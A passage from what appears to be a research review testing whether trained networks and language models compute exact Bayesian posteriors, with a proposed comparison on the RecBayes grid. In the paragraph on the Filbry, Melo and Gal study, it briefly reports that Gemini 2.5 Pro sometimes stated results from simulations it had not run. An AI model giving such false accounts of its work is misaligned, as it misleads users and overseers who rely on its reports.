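|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba, a newer recurrent design | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

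The LSTM matched the transformer when it only had to accumulate evidence, but when the hidden state moved, it did no better than a network with no memory. RecBayes may have the same problem, because its GRU is closely related to the LSTM and its teammates move out of view. However, its task is probably easier. The LSTM had to apply new probabilities in every sequence, whereas RecBayes has the same seven team-tasks throughout, and the recurrent networks of Lambrechts and of Kuo handled moving hidden states when the rules were fixed.

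Entropy is also an imperfect measure, because probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same entropy as 0.2 and 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues checked the full distributions of their main transformers and found a KL divergence of at most about 0.001, but they compared the four designs by entropy alone.

### Transformers and language models

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that, once a transformer has encoded the posterior weights of K known tasks, two more layers are enough to mix the tasks' predictions almost exactly. The proof does not establish whether training produces such weights.

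In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested transformers that learn to name the best slot machine from a record of earlier plays. In theory, with unlimited data, such a network becomes a Thompson sampler, which picks each machine with a probability equal to its posterior probability of being the best. Chen and colleagues checked whether these transformers had two properties that any Thompson sampler must have.

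One requirement is that equivalent records give equal probabilities. In these games, only the number of plays and the total reward of each machine matter, so sorting the plays from lowest reward to highest should change nothing. But sorting shifted the networks' choices systematically in every setting. A network built to ignore the order of plays passed the sorting test automatically, but it still failed when Chen and colleagues replaced the rewards with different ones that had the same totals.

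The other is the martingale property, which means that an agent can't expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average. In the hunt, an agent with even odds expects a step east half the time. That step would raise the greedy team's probability to 0.8, and any other move would lower it to 0.2, so the average is still 0.5. Chen and colleagues had the networks generate thousands of continuations of a record and averaged the resulting probabilities. One variant probably could not have passed, because it predicts the best machine's reward and so generates plays with rewards that are too high. A variant trained to continue the records of a real Thompson sampler was a fairer test, and it failed in all but two settings. In one family of games, it nevertheless earned almost as much as Thompson sampling.

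These tests show that the networks aren't exactly Bayesian, but not how far off they are. With 5,000 samples, even a small systematic deviation produces a tiny p-value. A sorted record of several hundred plays is also very unlike the training data, so the sorting failure may partly be a failure to generalise.

Language models can do better if they are allowed to calculate. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the full probabilities of an invented world with eight classes of protein and asked for the posterior after each of six experiments. Without reasoning, newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. All the models gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact agent did.

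The posteriors were nearly exact with reasoning switched on. One open model, Gemma-4-31B, matched the exact agent throughout. In a harder version of the task that requires simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the difficulty but sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact agent.

These models received their probability tables in the prompt, so they applied Bayes' rule without having to learn it from recordings. Good posteriors also don't ensure good choices. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, cites experiments in which language models' decisions didn't fit their stated probabilities. Kang treats a language model as drawing a hypothesis from the posterior and acting on it.

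### A team that is missing from the library

All the tests above use tasks like those in training. Suppose the agent joins an unfamiliar team whose predator steps east half the time, while the library contains only the greedy team, whose predator steps east with probability 0.8, and the teammate-aware team, whose predator does so with probability 0.2. If the predator steps east on 27 of 50 turns, the odds favour the greedy team by 4²⁷⁻²³, or 256:1. An exact table therefore assigns 99.6% probability to the greedy team, even though the agent's actual team is not in the library.

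But a greedy predator would step east about 40 times in 50, give or take three, so the 27 in the table is far too few. In general, a user can check for this kind of mismatch by adding up the log-likelihoods of the observations under the favoured model and comparing the total with what that model would normally produce.

RecBayes's classifier outputs only a posterior, so this check isn't available. For an unfamiliar team, the posterior depends on how the network happens to generalise, and it could be just as confident as for a known team. Ribeiro and colleagues leave unknown teams out of their experiments. The DreamerV3 version may allow a simple remedy, because it already trains a model to predict observations for each team-task. A user could monitor how well the model for the most probable team-task predicts the agent's observations, although nobody seems to have tried this.

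The convergence guarantees for Bayesian updating don't help here because they assume that the library contains the true model, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) relies on this condition for agents that predict their own actions as well as their environment, and Kang's proof that language models settle into stable play relies on it too. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) adds that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if its uncertainty were known. The paper proposes training methods that make agents behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge, and reports that these methods work in simple decision experiments.

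### Longer episodes and rare states

An exact update works the same way at step 500 as at step 5, whereas a network has only learned to update over the lengths it trained on, though it may generalise beyond them. Mikulik and colleagues' LSTMs trained on 20 steps and still did well at 30. The error of a transformer that Agarwal and colleagues tuned to track the moving hidden state rose gradually, from 0.000075 bits at its training length of 20 steps to 0.013 at 30 and 0.029 at 50.

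Good accuracy at the training length doesn't guarantee good accuracy on longer sequences. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a version of their model without attention in its top two layers, its error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 0.56 at 30 and 1.79 at 50. The largest possible uncertainty about five outcomes is 2.32 bits, so the predictions at 50 steps were nearly useless.

Language models may also give too little weight to long histories. Under Bayes' rule, log odds grow in proportion to the number of similar observations, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that they grow more slowly in language models. If 25 moves counted for only 5, for instance, a model would still correctly name the greedy team, but would give it a probability of about 0.98 when the exact posterior is almost 1.

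Episode length is the easiest of these problems to detect, since a user can count the steps and test longer episodes in advance. Such a test would be worth running on RecBayes, because a few of its episodes lasted hundreds of steps. Its long training recordings probably come mostly from early practice, when the agent still moved roughly at random.

A table written from the rules of the game is as accurate in rare states as in common ones. A table learned from counts may have an empty row for a rare state, but the user can see that its count is zero. A network's output includes no such count, and training does little to make it accurate in rare states. If one history in 10,000 leads to a state where the exact posterior is 0.8, an output of 0.99 raises the average training loss by only 0.00004.

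Networks vary in how badly they do on unusual histories. Lambrechts and colleagues found that memories contained less information about the belief state when the agent acted more randomly than usual, but that this information still increased with training. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on the moving-tiger problem with a hearing accuracy of 0.7 and tested them at 0.8. The predicting agent averaged −15.9, near the optimum, and RL² averaged −25.6. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), Reuter and colleagues found that transformers trained on synthetic data often stayed close to standard Bayesian methods when the test data came from a different distribution. A table built for an accuracy of 0.7 would also be wrong at 0.8, but a user who knew the new accuracy could correct it without retraining.

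### The missing comparison

RecBayes's experiments did not compare exact tables with a trained classifier on the same episodes in a mid-sized domain, and as of December 2026 no other published work seems to have done so. Katt and colleagues compared tables with BADDr's networks on small problems, but mainly by the reward the agents earned. The other tests against exact answers used at most a few hundred discrete states, or simple continuous ones, and none involved a team.

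The seven-by-seven *RecBayes* grid would suit a test comparing learned posteriors with exact ones. An exact update on this grid takes about 20 million multiplications for seven team-tasks, so an ordinary computer could process 1,000 episodes of 20 steps in minutes. The experimenter could then repeat the test with an unknown team, longer episodes and unusual starting positions.

The results would be easier to interpret with a third method in the comparison, a table filled by counting from the classifier's own training episodes, with the simulator supplying the hidden states. If this table did much worse than the classifier, the classifier's advantage would come from generalising between states. If both were far from the exact posterior, they would probably need more data. Comparing the classifier with the exact posterior would also show how much its error grows when the agent's own actions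 become evidence.
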